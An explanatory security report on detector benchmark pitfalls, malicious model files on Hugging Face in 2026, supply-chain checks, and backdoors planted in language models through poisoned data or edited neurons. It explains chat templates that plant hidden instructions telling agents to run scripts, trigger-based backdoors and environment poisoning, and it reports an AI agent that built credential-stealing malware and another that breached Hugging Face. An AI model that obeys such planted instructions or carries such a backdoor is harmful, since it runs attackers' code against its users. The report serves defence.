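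Agents that can read and run a whole program do far better than these scores suggest. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed evidence from real software and found that by October 2025 agents had discovered, confirmed and patched vulnerabilities without human help. Within months, open-weight models could also discover and confirm them. The number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026. Lbath and colleagues rate these systems by the share of their reports that prove correct, because nobody knows how many flaws they miss in real software. PrimeVul does count misses, but its scores apply to classifiers that read one function at a time. A team that buys or trains such a classifier can expect results closer to PrimeVul's than to BigVul's.

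### Malware tests with the wrong dates and proportions

Random splits also distort malware tests. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) retested two well-known Android malware detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about a tenth of them malicious. When they mixed the three years at random, F1 was 91 percent for DREBIN and 83 percent for MaMaDroid. When they trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the following two years, F1 fell to 58 and 32 percent.

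Malware comes in families of closely related programs. A random split into training and test data trains the detector on examples of almost every family, including families that did not yet exist when some of the test apps appeared. Pendlebury and colleagues call this temporal bias. It also arises when the harmless apps come from different years than the malicious ones. The detector can then learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by checking for functions that Android had only recently introduced.

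Pendlebury and colleagues call an unrealistic share of malware in a dataset spatial bias. Estimates for Android range from about 6 to 19 percent of apps, but MaMaDroid's best published score came from a collection that was 86 percent malware. When Pendlebury and colleagues used 90 percent malware for both training and testing, MaMaDroid scored 96 percent even when it was trained on older apps and tested on newer ones. That score means very little, because a program that flags every app would have an F1 of 94.7 percent on the same mix.

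Windows detectors hold up better in time-ordered tests, at least over short periods. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) updates the EMBER dataset with 3.2 million files and presents a detector trained on 52 weeks of them. On files from the next 12 weeks, the detector caught 94.5 percent of malware at a 1 percent false-positive rate, and Joyce and colleagues conclude that it resists small changes over time. *AsmRAG* (2026) tested an EMBER-type detector on a different set of files, which were up to about 18 months newer than its training data. The detector's F1 fell from 94.8 percent on the earliest quarter of the files to 90.5 percent on the latest quarter.

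These averages are reassuring partly because most new malware belongs to old families. Joyce and colleagues separately tested the detector on 2,709 malicious files from 75 families absent from the training set. A score combining precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with the share of malware caught fell to 0.90, from 0.997 on the full test set. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because precision falls when malware is rare, and malware made up less than 1 percent of the files in the smaller test but half of those in the full one. They also report the chance that the detector scores a random malicious file above a random harmless one, which does not depend on the share of malware. It fell from 0.997 to 0.954 when the malicious files were the 6,315 that every antivirus engine had at first missed.

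A detector can also rank files well but miss malware because its alarm threshold no longer fits. In *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026), a detector tested on malware from an unfamiliar collection ranked it above harmless files about 95 percent of the time, but missed about half of it when using the threshold chosen on the original collection.

### How rare malware changes the meaning of an alarm

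A detector's precision depends on how common malware is where it works. If *d* is the share of malware it catches, *f* its false-positive rate and *m* the share of files that are malicious, then

precision = *dm* / (*dm* + *f*(1 − *m*)).

A detector that catches 99 percent of malicious files and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones will have a precision of 99 percent in a test of 100,000 files, half of them malicious, because it raises 49,500 correct alarms and 500 false ones. If only one file in 1,000 is malicious, its precision falls to about 9 percent. In 100,000 files, it catches 99 of the 100 malicious ones but also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only 99 of its 1,098 alarms are correct.

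EMBER2024's test set is half malicious by design. The detector that Joyce and colleagues trained would have a precision of about 99 percent on it. If only one file in 1,000 were malicious, precision would fall below 9 percent, even with the same detection and false-positive rates. To make even half the alarms correct at that level of malware, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.1 percent.

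The right value of *m* depends on where the detector is used. Pendlebury and colleagues note that malware is a minority of network traffic and of Android apps, but a majority in some studies of program downloads. The right value can also change as attackers change their behaviour, so a precision measured last year may no longer apply.

False alarms matter because analysts can review only a limited number of alerts. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a large company's network that produced about 415,000 events a day. Simple matching rules found 73 percent of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When Canale kept only the highest-scoring alerts, allowing up to 100 false alarms a day, the same rules found 1 percent of the attacks.

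### Software missing from the training data

A detector can have a low overall false-positive rate and still almost always flag one group of harmless programs as malware. In November, Canale measured this on real files in a separate experiment. He trained MalConv, a detector that reads a file's raw bytes, on malware and harmless Windows software, but left out harmless programs built with one common set of Microsoft tools. The missing programs included PowerShell, a Windows automation tool that both administrators and attackers use.

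MalConv flagged 0.09 percent of the familiar kinds of harmless software for further analysis, but 29.9 percent of the kind missing from its training data. It gave 18 percent of these unfamiliar programs a malware score above 0.999. An alarm threshold high enough to keep false alarms on them to 1 percent or less would have missed all the malware. A second version that read whole files, instead of only part of long ones, did no better. Canale concludes that the model had partly learned to recognize which tools produced a file. A different detector, which used measurements of a file's structure, still caught 99.2 percent of malware when the same software was missing from its training data, so the choice of what to measure can limit the harm from incomplete data.

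A detector can also make the reverse error, classing a file as safe because of features that have nothing to do with what the program does. In 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber reported that Cylance's machine-learning detector heavily weighted features found in a popular video game. Malware that shared those features could pass as harmless. Overall test scores barely reflected this weakness, because hardly any malware in circulation resembled the game.

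Detectors have a similar but smaller problem with rare platforms. Linux programs make up 1 percent of EMBER2024's training files. A detector trained on all file types ranked a malicious file above a harmless one 98.9 percent of the time for Linux, compared with 99.8 percent for 32-bit Windows programs. A detector trained only on the Linux files reached 99.3 percent. Part of the remaining gap may arise because EMBER2024 records fewer measurements for files that are not Windows programs.

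The training data for vulnerability detectors lacks variety in programming languages and projects. BigVul, DiverseVul and PrimeVul contain only C and C++ code, so scores on them provide no direct evidence of how well a detector works on Python or JavaScript. A few projects also supply much of the code. After Zhang and Chen merged and corrected the three datasets, the Linux kernel and Chrome supplied 37 percent of the functions, and ten project groups supplied half.

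Labelling rules can exclude small developers' software from a dataset. In EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues labelled a file harmless only if no antivirus engine flagged it at least 30 days after it first appeared, and malicious if at least five unrelated engines did. They discarded everything in between. Pendlebury and colleagues similarly left out the roughly 13 percent of apps in their source collection that had one to three detections. These rules give cleaner labels, but they keep an obscure installer or remote-administration tool out of the harmless class if a single engine wrongly flags it. The detector is then neither trained nor tested on such programs, so its measured false-positive rate is probably too low for an organisation that uses many of them. Neither study measured the size of this underestimate.

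### Checks a team can run

The simplest check is to sort the data by date, train on the older part and test on the newer part, but reliable dates are hard to get. A Windows program carries a compilation date, which its developer can set to anything. Raff and Kapoor (2026), in *Trouble With Time*, compared these dates with the days on which VirusTotal first received 2.9 million EMBER2024 files. Large disagreements were about as common among harmless files as among malicious ones, so attackers falsifying dates are probably not the only cause. The VirusTotal date is more trustworthy, but it shows only that a file existed by then, and Raff and Kapoor cite earlier work in which a vendor saw files up to 100 days sooner. They also trained models to estimate the date from a file's contents, but none could put the files in a useful order. Even correct dates don't fix the other faults. EMBER2024, for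 example, is in proper time order, but half of its test files are malicious.

A team can also calculate separate error rates for the groups of files that matter to it, such as Linux programs, administration tools, in-house software and each programming language. This would have exposed MalConv's trouble with the missing Microsoft software, but only if someone had thought to test that group. Error rates measured on small groups are imprecise. If a detector raises no false alarms on 300 harmless files, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 harmless files without a false alarm, which is as many harmless Linux files as the whole EMBER2024 test set contains.

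Researchers audit labels by choosing examples at random and independently determining the correct label for each. Ding and colleagues checked 50 functions per dataset, enough to tell a bad dataset from a good one but not to measure accuracy precisely. If 46 of 50 labels are correct, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 81 to 97 percent. Zhang and Chen audited 35,849 functions by having an AI agent rebuild old versions of programs and try to trigger each supposed flaw. This took about 20 minutes per function and cost $60,000 in total, or less than $2 per function. Two reviewers who did not know the agent's decisions agreed with at least 90 percent of those they sampled in every dataset. However, the agent left 22 percent of the functions undecided, and these are probably among the hardest. The audit also covered only functions labelled vulnerable, so any real flaws in the far more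 numerous functions labelled harmless would remain in the data and teach a detector to ignore such flaws.

After deployment, a team can watch for drift, a change over time in the files that reach the detector or in the scores it gives them. This needs no labels, so it can warn the team before analysts have confirmed any errors. However, measured drift may not rise when accuracy falls. Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026), in *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, trained simple classifiers on successive periods of EMBER2024 and measured how much their rules changed. They tried several ways of dividing time and comparing rules, but only one showed drift rising as accuracy fell for every pair of malware families. That method compared the importance of each feature across two-month periods.

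When drift appears, the team can retrain the detector or use recent files to choose a new alarm threshold. Neither fix is permanent, and an extended version of the Android study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time. Drift monitoring can also miss a gap in the training data that was present from the start. If administrators have always used PowerShell and the team uses its first month of live data as the baseline, a detector that never trained on PowerShell will keep raising the same false alarms, and the monitoring will show no drift.

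## Malicious model files on Hugging Face in 2026

Wrong labels and unrepresentative datasets damage what a model learns, but an attacker can also leave the weights alone and tamper with the files that store them. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, where a repository is the folder that holds one model's files and their change history. Düzgün, who writes for the security project Malspark, ran the scan on 26 November. Five repositories contained malicious models, and their download counts had reached 2,428 by the next day.

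All five models used GGUF, a format that packs a whole language model into one file for programs such as llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama. They came from two accounts, timdedid and Mir2k. The timdedid account had uploaded three models with "cyber" and "uncensored" in their names and pitched them at security users, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). Mir2k had uploaded two uncensored models with no mention of security work.

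An uncensored model is one that has had its tendency to refuse requests removed. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the hub had more than 6,500 of them in July. Security staff have legitimate reasons to want these models, because analysing an attack can look much like preparing one. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the safety guardrails of leading models blocked malware analysis by Hugging Face's own staff in July, so they turned to GLM, an open model.

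The three "cyber" models accounted for 482 of the downloads, about a fifth, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). They were identical copies of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights, although one had "qwen3.8" in its name. The number of people affected is unknown. Düzgün's headline mentions more than 2,400 victims, but Düzgün explains in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, and nobody has published a count of infected computers.

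### How an ordinary model carried the attack

A GGUF file begins with a table of settings and an index, followed by the model's weights, which are stored in arrays called tensors. The index gives the position of each tensor, and the software that loads the model reads only the parts of the file listed there. An attacker can therefore append a complete program after the last tensor without changing the model's answers. Mir2k did this in both files, adding an 11.47 MB Windows program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. The program does nothing until something extracts and starts it.

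The settings also include a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the text the model receives. It runs before every reply and can add instructions that never appear in the chat window. Mir2k's template added an instruction to begin each answer with a command. A user who pasted that command into PowerShell would have extracted and started the hidden program, which steals browser passwords, records keystrokes and mines cryptocurrency.

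When a user's message included a certain common phrase, the template in the timdedid models added a fake system instruction for any AI agent able to run commands to download and run a script. The models contained no hidden program. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

Loading these models did no harm by itself. Mir2k needed a user to paste the command, while timdedid needed an agent with permission to run commands and a model that followed the planted instruction. These conditions are not unusual in security work, where analysts often copy commands and may connect an agent to a command line to investigate alerts.

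Mir2k also changed its models after publishing them. It uploaded them with clean templates on 22 and 24 November, then replaced both templates twice on 26 November, so an analyst who read the templates on 25 November would have found nothing wrong with them. People who downloaded the models before the replacements received the hidden program without the command that starts it.

Accounts of the removal differ partly because they describe different days. Düzgün found all five models online on 27 November, and Faisal reported on 28 November that Hugging Face had disabled them, so Hugging Face acted on one of those two days. Faisal's report gave a download total of 2,807. Its headline gives 2,428 as the total before the takedown, but that was not the final count. The German site KIberblick checked Hugging Face's programming interface on 29 November and found all five disabled (*Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen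 auf Hugging Face*, 2026). Copies remained on users' machines, and KIberblick found one of the timdedid files still available that day in Ollama's public library, with 173 downloads.

The five cases among 3.27 million repositories came from a scan for altered templates and data hidden in GGUF files, which only 226,310 of the repositories contained. It would not find malicious Python code, which attackers used in other campaigns that autumn. Broader scans raise far more warnings. The Next Web (2026) reported that by May, Protect AI, which scans Hugging Face's library, had flagged about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, about 1.3 percent of the more than four million it had examined. A warning is not a confirmed attack, so the true share of malicious models lies between these two figures, probably much nearer the lower one.

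### Why loading some models runs code

With some other formats, loading the model is enough to run an attacker's code. Older model files for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, use pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and those instructions can call other functions, including ones that start programs.

Hugging Face checks pickle files with Picklescan, which compares the functions they call with a list of dangerous ones. The security firm ReversingLabs points out that attackers can use functions missing from the list. It also found broken malicious pickle files that Picklescan could not scan properly. A broken file can still do harm because Python carries out the instructions in order and may reach the malicious ones before the damaged part. PyTorch 2.6 and later restrict by default what a pickle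 file may do, which blocks most simple pickle attacks.

Attackers can also use the Python code supplied with a model. Some models have a design that standard software does not support, so their developers publish code for loading them. Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used library for loading models, is meant to run such code only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting. The code then has the same access to the computer as the user's own programs, and it can run before the library reads any weights.

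The safetensors format removes the risk from the weights file itself. It stores each tensor's numbers, name, shape and position, and contains no instructions to run. Its loader also rejects a file unless the listed tensors fill it exactly, so Mir2k could not have appended a program to one.

However, safetensors protects only the weights file. A model in this format still has a chat template, usually in a separate file, and timdedid's method would work there too. The repository can also contain Python code. Düzgün notes that researchers showed in 2021 how to hide malware in the least significant digits of the weights, and safetensors would store those digits like any others. Another program would have to extract the malware. The format does not prevent harmful behaviour that an attacker has trained into the weights.

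Users of safetensors also depend on the software that loads the rest of the model. On 4 June Pluto Security, a security company, disclosed a flaw in Transformers that let a malicious configuration file run code even with `trust_remote_code` turned off, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026). An ordinary command for loading a model triggered the flaw. Organisations use that setting to examine unfamiliar models safely, so the flaw exposed people who had followed Hugging Face's advice. *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) lists cloud credentials and remote login keys among the information at risk.

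A security team should therefore keep the software it uses to load models up to date, and first open an unfamiliar model on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or keys. Isolation limits the damage from flaws that nobody has reported yet.

### Imitations of Qwen2, Llama and an OpenAI release

In October, Pluto Security reported a campaign that relied on users allowing custom code to run. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts. The repositories posed as small test versions of Alibaba's older Qwen2 model and targeted people who run models on servers with graphics cards.

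The most popular fake contained no model. Its code installed a program that used the server to mine cryptocurrency, and some versions also gave the attacker remote access. Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the first accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. At the end of October, Hugging Face had blocked the main fake, but a copy under another account was still online.

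That fake had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, but Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received only about $5,000. It also saw nine machines, apparently from a single cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed. A popular malicious model may therefore have far fewer victims than downloads.

In November an AI agent published malicious models on Hugging Face. The security firm JFrog traced a fake Llama model, uploaded on 24 November, to an agent called ARTEX, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the model's files contained a program for stealing credentials. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the program on its own machine and published that machine's secrets on Hugging Face. JFrog learned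 about the operation from these secrets, which included an OpenAI key and a database password. It has not identified the person directing the agent.

The fake Llama model could run its code through Python files, two malicious pickle files, or a chat template written to escape the restricted environment in which Transformers runs templates. That environment blocks the escape, but some servers run templates without it. The restriction would not have stopped the models in Düzgün's scan, because their templates only added text to the conversation, as templates are supposed to do.

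Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a fake Mistral model with no weights. It had no pickle files to scan, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. Hugging Face disabled 13 of the account's repositories that day. Only two posed as usable models, while nine tested how software handled malformed files. JFrog found no sign that the program had collected data from a real victim.

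Both fakes searched the servers that loaded them for passwords and access tokens, and sent any they found to the attacker's own Hugging Face repository. A company that blocks unfamiliar websites might still let this traffic through, since its model servers need to reach Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup recommends letting those servers download from Hugging Face but blocking uploads.

Impersonation had already worked on a larger scale in May. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter release that had over 200,000 downloads and appeared among the hub's top trending repositories. The attacker had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word and included a script that installed password-stealing malware on Windows machines.

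| Campaign in 2026 | Known reach | What the victim had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, May | More than 200,000 downloads | Run a script supplied with the model |
| Qwen2 imitations, September and October | More than 32,000 downloads | Load the model with custom code allowed |
| Fake Llama and Mistral models, November | No known victims | Load the model with custom code allowed, or open the Llama version with other unsafe settings |
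| Mir2k, November | 1,946 downloads by 27 November | Paste a command from the model's answer |
| timdedid, November | 482 downloads by 27 November | Give an agent permission to run commands |

High download counts and trending status are therefore poor evidence that a model is genuine. KIberblick advises following a link from the developer's website instead of searching the hub for a model's name. It also advises checking how long an account has been active. Mir2k was a new account that had created 12 empty repositories named after models people expected developers to release, presumably to fill them later.

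Automatic scanning is also weak evidence that a model is safe. Protect AI's and JFrog's scanners on the hub looked for known malware and risky file formats but missed the malicious Python code in the main Qwen2 imitation. Antivirus and pickle scanners flagged nothing in Mir2k's files. KIberblick adds that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files smaller than 2 GB. A model with eight billion weights takes up about 4 GB even when each weight is rounded to four bits.

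### Checksums and pinned versions

The simplest way to check a downloaded file is with a checksum, or hash. A function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short number, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different number. The developer publishes the checksum of the original file, and the user calculates the checksum of the downloaded copy and compares the two.

If a downloaded file's checksum matches the published one, the user has the same file that the developer hashed. The match does not show who made the file or whether it is safe. It also offers little protection if the checksum and the file are on the same page, because an attacker who controls the page can replace both.

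Checksums also help find files already known to be malicious. KIberblick identified the copy on Ollama by comparing its checksum with the one Düzgün had published, without downloading the model. A company can search its servers and internal model stores in the same way, which will find a malicious file even if someone has renamed it, but not a version that differs by even one byte.

Pinning a download to a specific commit protects against later changes to the model. Hugging Face keeps its repositories in Git, a version-control system that gives each commit an identifier calculated from its contents. A download script that specifies only the model's name normally fetches the latest version, but one that also specifies a commit fetches that exact version or fails.

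A team that had reviewed and pinned one of Mir2k's models on 25 November would not have received the template that Mir2k added the next day. However, the pinned file would still have contained the hidden program, because pinning also preserves anything the review missed. A team that pins a model still has to review each new version before adopting it.

Pinning also helps when someone else takes over a model's name. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that software and cloud catalogues could request a model by name after its owner had deleted or transferred it. An attacker who takes over the old name can then supply different files. Unit 42 found the problem in Microsoft's and Google's AI platforms and in thousands of open-source projects. If the request includes a commit from the original repository, the download should fail because the attacker's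 repository will not contain that commit.

### Signatures and provenance records

A digital signature connects a file to a publisher. The publisher creates two linked keys, keeps one private and makes the other public. To sign a model, the publisher calculates checksums for its files and uses the private key to produce a signature from them. A user then recalculates the checksums and uses the public key to verify the signature.

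A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed these files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the model is sound. Mir2k could have validly signed its own malicious files. A signature is useful only if the user trusts the signer and knows that the key belongs to them, so the user should get the key, or confirmation of it, from somewhere other than the repository.

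The signature should cover every file in the repository. If Cisco signed only the weights of Foundation-Sec-8B, an attacker could copy them and add a malicious template or Python file, and the signature on the weights would still be valid.

A signing key held by the developer also makes users less dependent on the hub. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's internal systems and stole credentials. The company told Axios and others that it had seen no evidence of tampering with public models, but a new user with no independent signature or checksum had to rely on that statement.

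A provenance record shows how the publisher made a model file, which a signature alone does not. It lists the checksums of the finished model and of its inputs, such as the base model and the training data, along with the tools and settings used and the person or system that did the work. The maker signs the record so that others can detect changes to it.

To check the record, a user verifies its signature and compares the listed checksum with that of the downloaded model. The user then does the same for each input, back to the original developer's files. This is particularly useful for conversions, such as a GGUF version of Foundation-Sec-8B, because users cannot compare them directly with the original. The record can identify Cisco's file and the conversion that produced the GGUF version.

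The record is only a statement by whoever signed it, and an uploader can invent one. A record produced by an independent build service is better evidence, and repeating the conversion and getting an identical file is better still. Even a complete and accurate record does not prove that the training data were true or that the model behaves well.

A team can avoid relying on a stranger's conversion by downloading the developer's original files and converting them itself. It can then keep the result in an internal registry, where all its staff get their models. Ganglani (2026), in *Local Model Registry GGUF [2026]*, recommends recording checksums and provenance there, testing each model before release, and keeping a way to return to an earlier version.

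The registry is also a good place to clean files. Staff can replace the built-in chat template with one they have reviewed. Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, can detect suspicious templates and rebuild a GGUF file without the hidden data. The tool first appeared on 27 November. KIberblick had not tested it and advises reading its code and running it in isolation. Rebuilding a file this way does not change the weights, so any harmful behaviour an attacker has trained into them remains.

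## Hidden behaviour planted through poisoned training data or edited weights

Virus and pickle scanners do not detect a backdoor in a model's weights, because a file with such a backdoor can be well formed and contain only numbers. An attacker can plant the backdoor by poisoning the model's training data or by editing the weights of a finished model.

Researchers have known for years that both poisoned training data and edited weights can plant hidden behaviour. In 2017 the study BadNets poisoned the training pictures of an image classifier, so that a small patch in a picture made the classifier mislabel it. In 2023 researchers at Mithril Security edited an open-weight language model, GPT-J-6B, to repeat one chosen falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face. Their model, PoisonGPT, still scored normally on standard benchmarks, as Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) recount in *Lazare, veni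 foras*. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately fine-tuned backdoors into language models and found that the backdoors survived ordinary safety training.

### A few hundred documents

Most language models get their general abilities from pretraining, the long first stage of training on text from the web. Anyone can publish there, so how practical poisoning is depends mainly on how much text an attacker would have to publish.

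Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on datasets of 6 to 260 billion tokens. They added documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. About 250 documents planted this backdoor regardless of model size. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest, according to Davies and Gal (2025), two members of the team, but the extra clean text did not weaken the attack. The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models* puts the poisoned share at 0.00016 percent of the data. That is about 416,000 tokens in the largest dataset.

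Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needs to control some percentage of the data, which would make large datasets safer than small ones. If an attacker needed 0.1 percent of FineWeb's roughly 15 trillion tokens, that would be 15 billion tokens, about three times the cleaned corpus behind Foundation-Sec-8B, whereas one person could write 250 documents.

Filtering is also harder because the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays nearly constant. If an attacker publishes 25,000 poisoned pages, even a filter that removes 99 percent of them leaves 250, which may still be enough for the attack to work.

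The pattern was observed in models of up to 13 billion weights, and the largest models today are far bigger. It was also observed for an easy task, producing gibberish. Almost any meaningless output counts as gibberish, whereas a harmful command has to be correct to the character before a computer will run it. Gibberish also gives the attacker little beyond an interruption, and the user notices it immediately. An attacker who wants an AI agent to run a command needs the planted behaviour to last through all the later training that turns a pretrained model into an agent.

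### From gibberish to commands

In October, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested that harder task in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained three models of Alibaba's Qwen3 design from scratch on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, replacing at most 0.1 percent with poisoned data. They then trained each model on clean data to work as an agent that runs commands in a terminal. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from an attacker's server.

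They compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads, such as a web page or support ticket. The other was a type of file path that could appear naturally in requests from the targeted company's staff. The table gives the share of test requests on which the attack succeeded when 0.1 percent of the pretraining data was poisoned.

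| Model size | Ordinary file path in the user's request | Rare string planted in other text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Hu and colleagues ran each request 32 times and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the command at least once. The chance of an attack succeeding on a single run is therefore lower than these figures. They chose this measure because an attacker needs only one success and a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times.

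At 0.1 percent, the poison amounted to about 500,000 short documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500, which is ten times the number in the gibberish experiments but a similar amount of text, because the documents were shorter. With 2,500 documents, the attack succeeded on 1.4 percent of requests. This test used the rare string, the weaker trigger, so the matching result for 500,000 documents is 20.0 percent, not the 92.7 percent in the table. The small figures are noisy, since each lower rate had only one training run and 50,000 documents did slightly worse than 2,500. These results do not support the idea that 250 documents can make an agent reliably run an attacker's command, but they do not rule it out for the ordinary trigger, which the lower-rate runs did not include.

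The attack's success depended heavily on the form of the poisoned documents. When they imitated conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger, the attack on the largest model succeeded on only 3.2 percent of requests containing the file path. The 92.7 percent success rate came from documents that stated, in ordinary technical prose, that the command belonged with the trigger. Hu and colleagues suggest that training on clean data easily overwrites an imitated response but not a false belief, because nothing in the clean data contradicts the belief.

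That is a problem for anyone collecting security text, because a filter for relevant technical pages would probably accept many of the poisoned documents, which took forms such as changelogs, forum answers and operating instructions. Specialised collections are also small, so fewer poisoned documents are needed to reach a given share. In a corpus of 5.1 billion tokens, like Cisco's, 0.1 percent is about 5 million tokens, or roughly 25,000 documents of the length Hu and colleagues used. However, Cisco's team continued training an existing model, while Hu and colleagues trained theirs from scratch, so the success rates may not carry over.

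Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 percent on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 percent for a clean model. On a standard set of command-line tasks without the trigger, the poisoned agents never issued the malicious command. The backdoor was barely visible straight after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned how an agent issues commands. It emerged when Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on clean examples of agents at work. A security team that tests a base model, finds nothing and then fine-tunes it on its own clean records could bring out a backdoor in the same way.

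### Poison in the fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, so an attacker who can reach one needs to plant fewer poisoned examples. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) examined three ways an attacker could compromise an agent's training. The attacker can supply poisoned fine-tuning examples or publish a base model that already contains a backdoor. The third way, which they call environment poisoning, requires no access to the dataset or the model.

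Developers often save money by fine-tuning a cheaper model on recordings of a powerful "teacher" agent carrying out tasks. Environment poisoning exploits this practice. An attacker hides instructions and a trigger in a web page or in the output of a tool. If the teacher follows the instructions, its mistake becomes a training example, and the cheaper model learns to perform the same action whenever the trigger appears.

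Boisvert and colleagues tested the three routes on simulated customer-service and web-browsing tasks, using open-weight models with three to eight billion weights. For environment poisoning, 200 of about 4,000 customer-service recordings and 1,242 of about 54,000 web-browsing recordings contained the attack. All three routes produced working backdoors, and a small number of poisoned examples made an agent leak confidential user information more than 80 percent of the time. The agents still completed their normal tasks. Four guardrail models, which screen an agent's inputs or actions for danger, failed to stop the attack, as did a defence that inspects weights.

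For the base-model route, Boisvert and colleagues first trained a model on data that was one-quarter or one-half poisoned, then fine-tuned it on clean data. Because so much of the data was poisoned, the experiment tests whether a strong backdoor survives clean fine-tuning and provides little evidence about how few examples would plant one.

Security teams are unusually exposed to environment poisoning because their agents routinely read material that attackers wrote. A triage agent opens phishing pages, reads strings taken from malware and searches logs full of hostile requests. If the team saves the agent's work to train a smaller model, an attacker who fools the agent during an investigation may also get an example into the training data. Reviewing the recorded actions before training, especially any that sent data out or changed a system, would catch the cruder cases.

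Microsoft's security staff gave a related warning about programming assistants on 12 November 2026. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to an attacker's code running on the user's machine.

Such tampering has become cheap. In July the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear altered an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100, as Priyadarshini (2026) reports in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. Ten training examples were enough, according to Antipov (2026) in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта*. The model then regularly wrote code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands remotely, even on subjects the examples had not covered. Paxton-Fear found that large models were easier to alter than small ones, which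 fits the pattern in the pretraining experiments.

Antipov's account gives no success rate and mentions no trigger. A team that reviews a few samples has a fair chance of noticing a model that writes flawed code on every subject, but no such chance if the flaws appear only in response to a well-chosen trigger. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes coding models that inserted a potentially malicious change whenever the task concerned the Linux kernel but behaved normally on every other task the researcher tried. Training each model took between 14 minutes and a few hours on one graphics processor.

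A classifier can carry the same kind of backdoor. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes an altered model that took 30 minutes on one graphics card and fewer than 100 examples to make. If used to detect phishing, the model would mark any email from one chosen domain as safe, however malicious. A buyer who tested such a filter on ordinary phishing would see it perform well.

All of these are demonstrations. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) noted in July that there was no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model. This is somewhat reassuring about the well-known releases, but less so about the thousands of fine-tuned and converted copies, which few people examine. Because there are no reliable tests, a careful attacker might also leave no public evidence.

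### Editing a handful of neurons

An attacker who already has a copy of the weights needs little or no training data. In November, Zeng and colleagues, all at Microsoft, published a method called Lazarus. It works on neurons, which are small units inside a model. Each neuron computes a number from the text so far, and that number makes some next tokens more likely and others less likely. Each layer of a model has thousands of neurons, and some contribute almost nothing on ordinary text.

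Lazarus repurposes a few of these nearly unused neurons in the model's last layer. After the edit, they stay inactive until the trigger appears, then activate one after another. Each forces the model to output one token of the attacker's command, so a longer command needs more neurons. A short command is enough, because it can fetch a much longer program from the internet. The attacker does not change the chat template or add any code, and normal answers hardly change because the neurons contributed so little before the edit.

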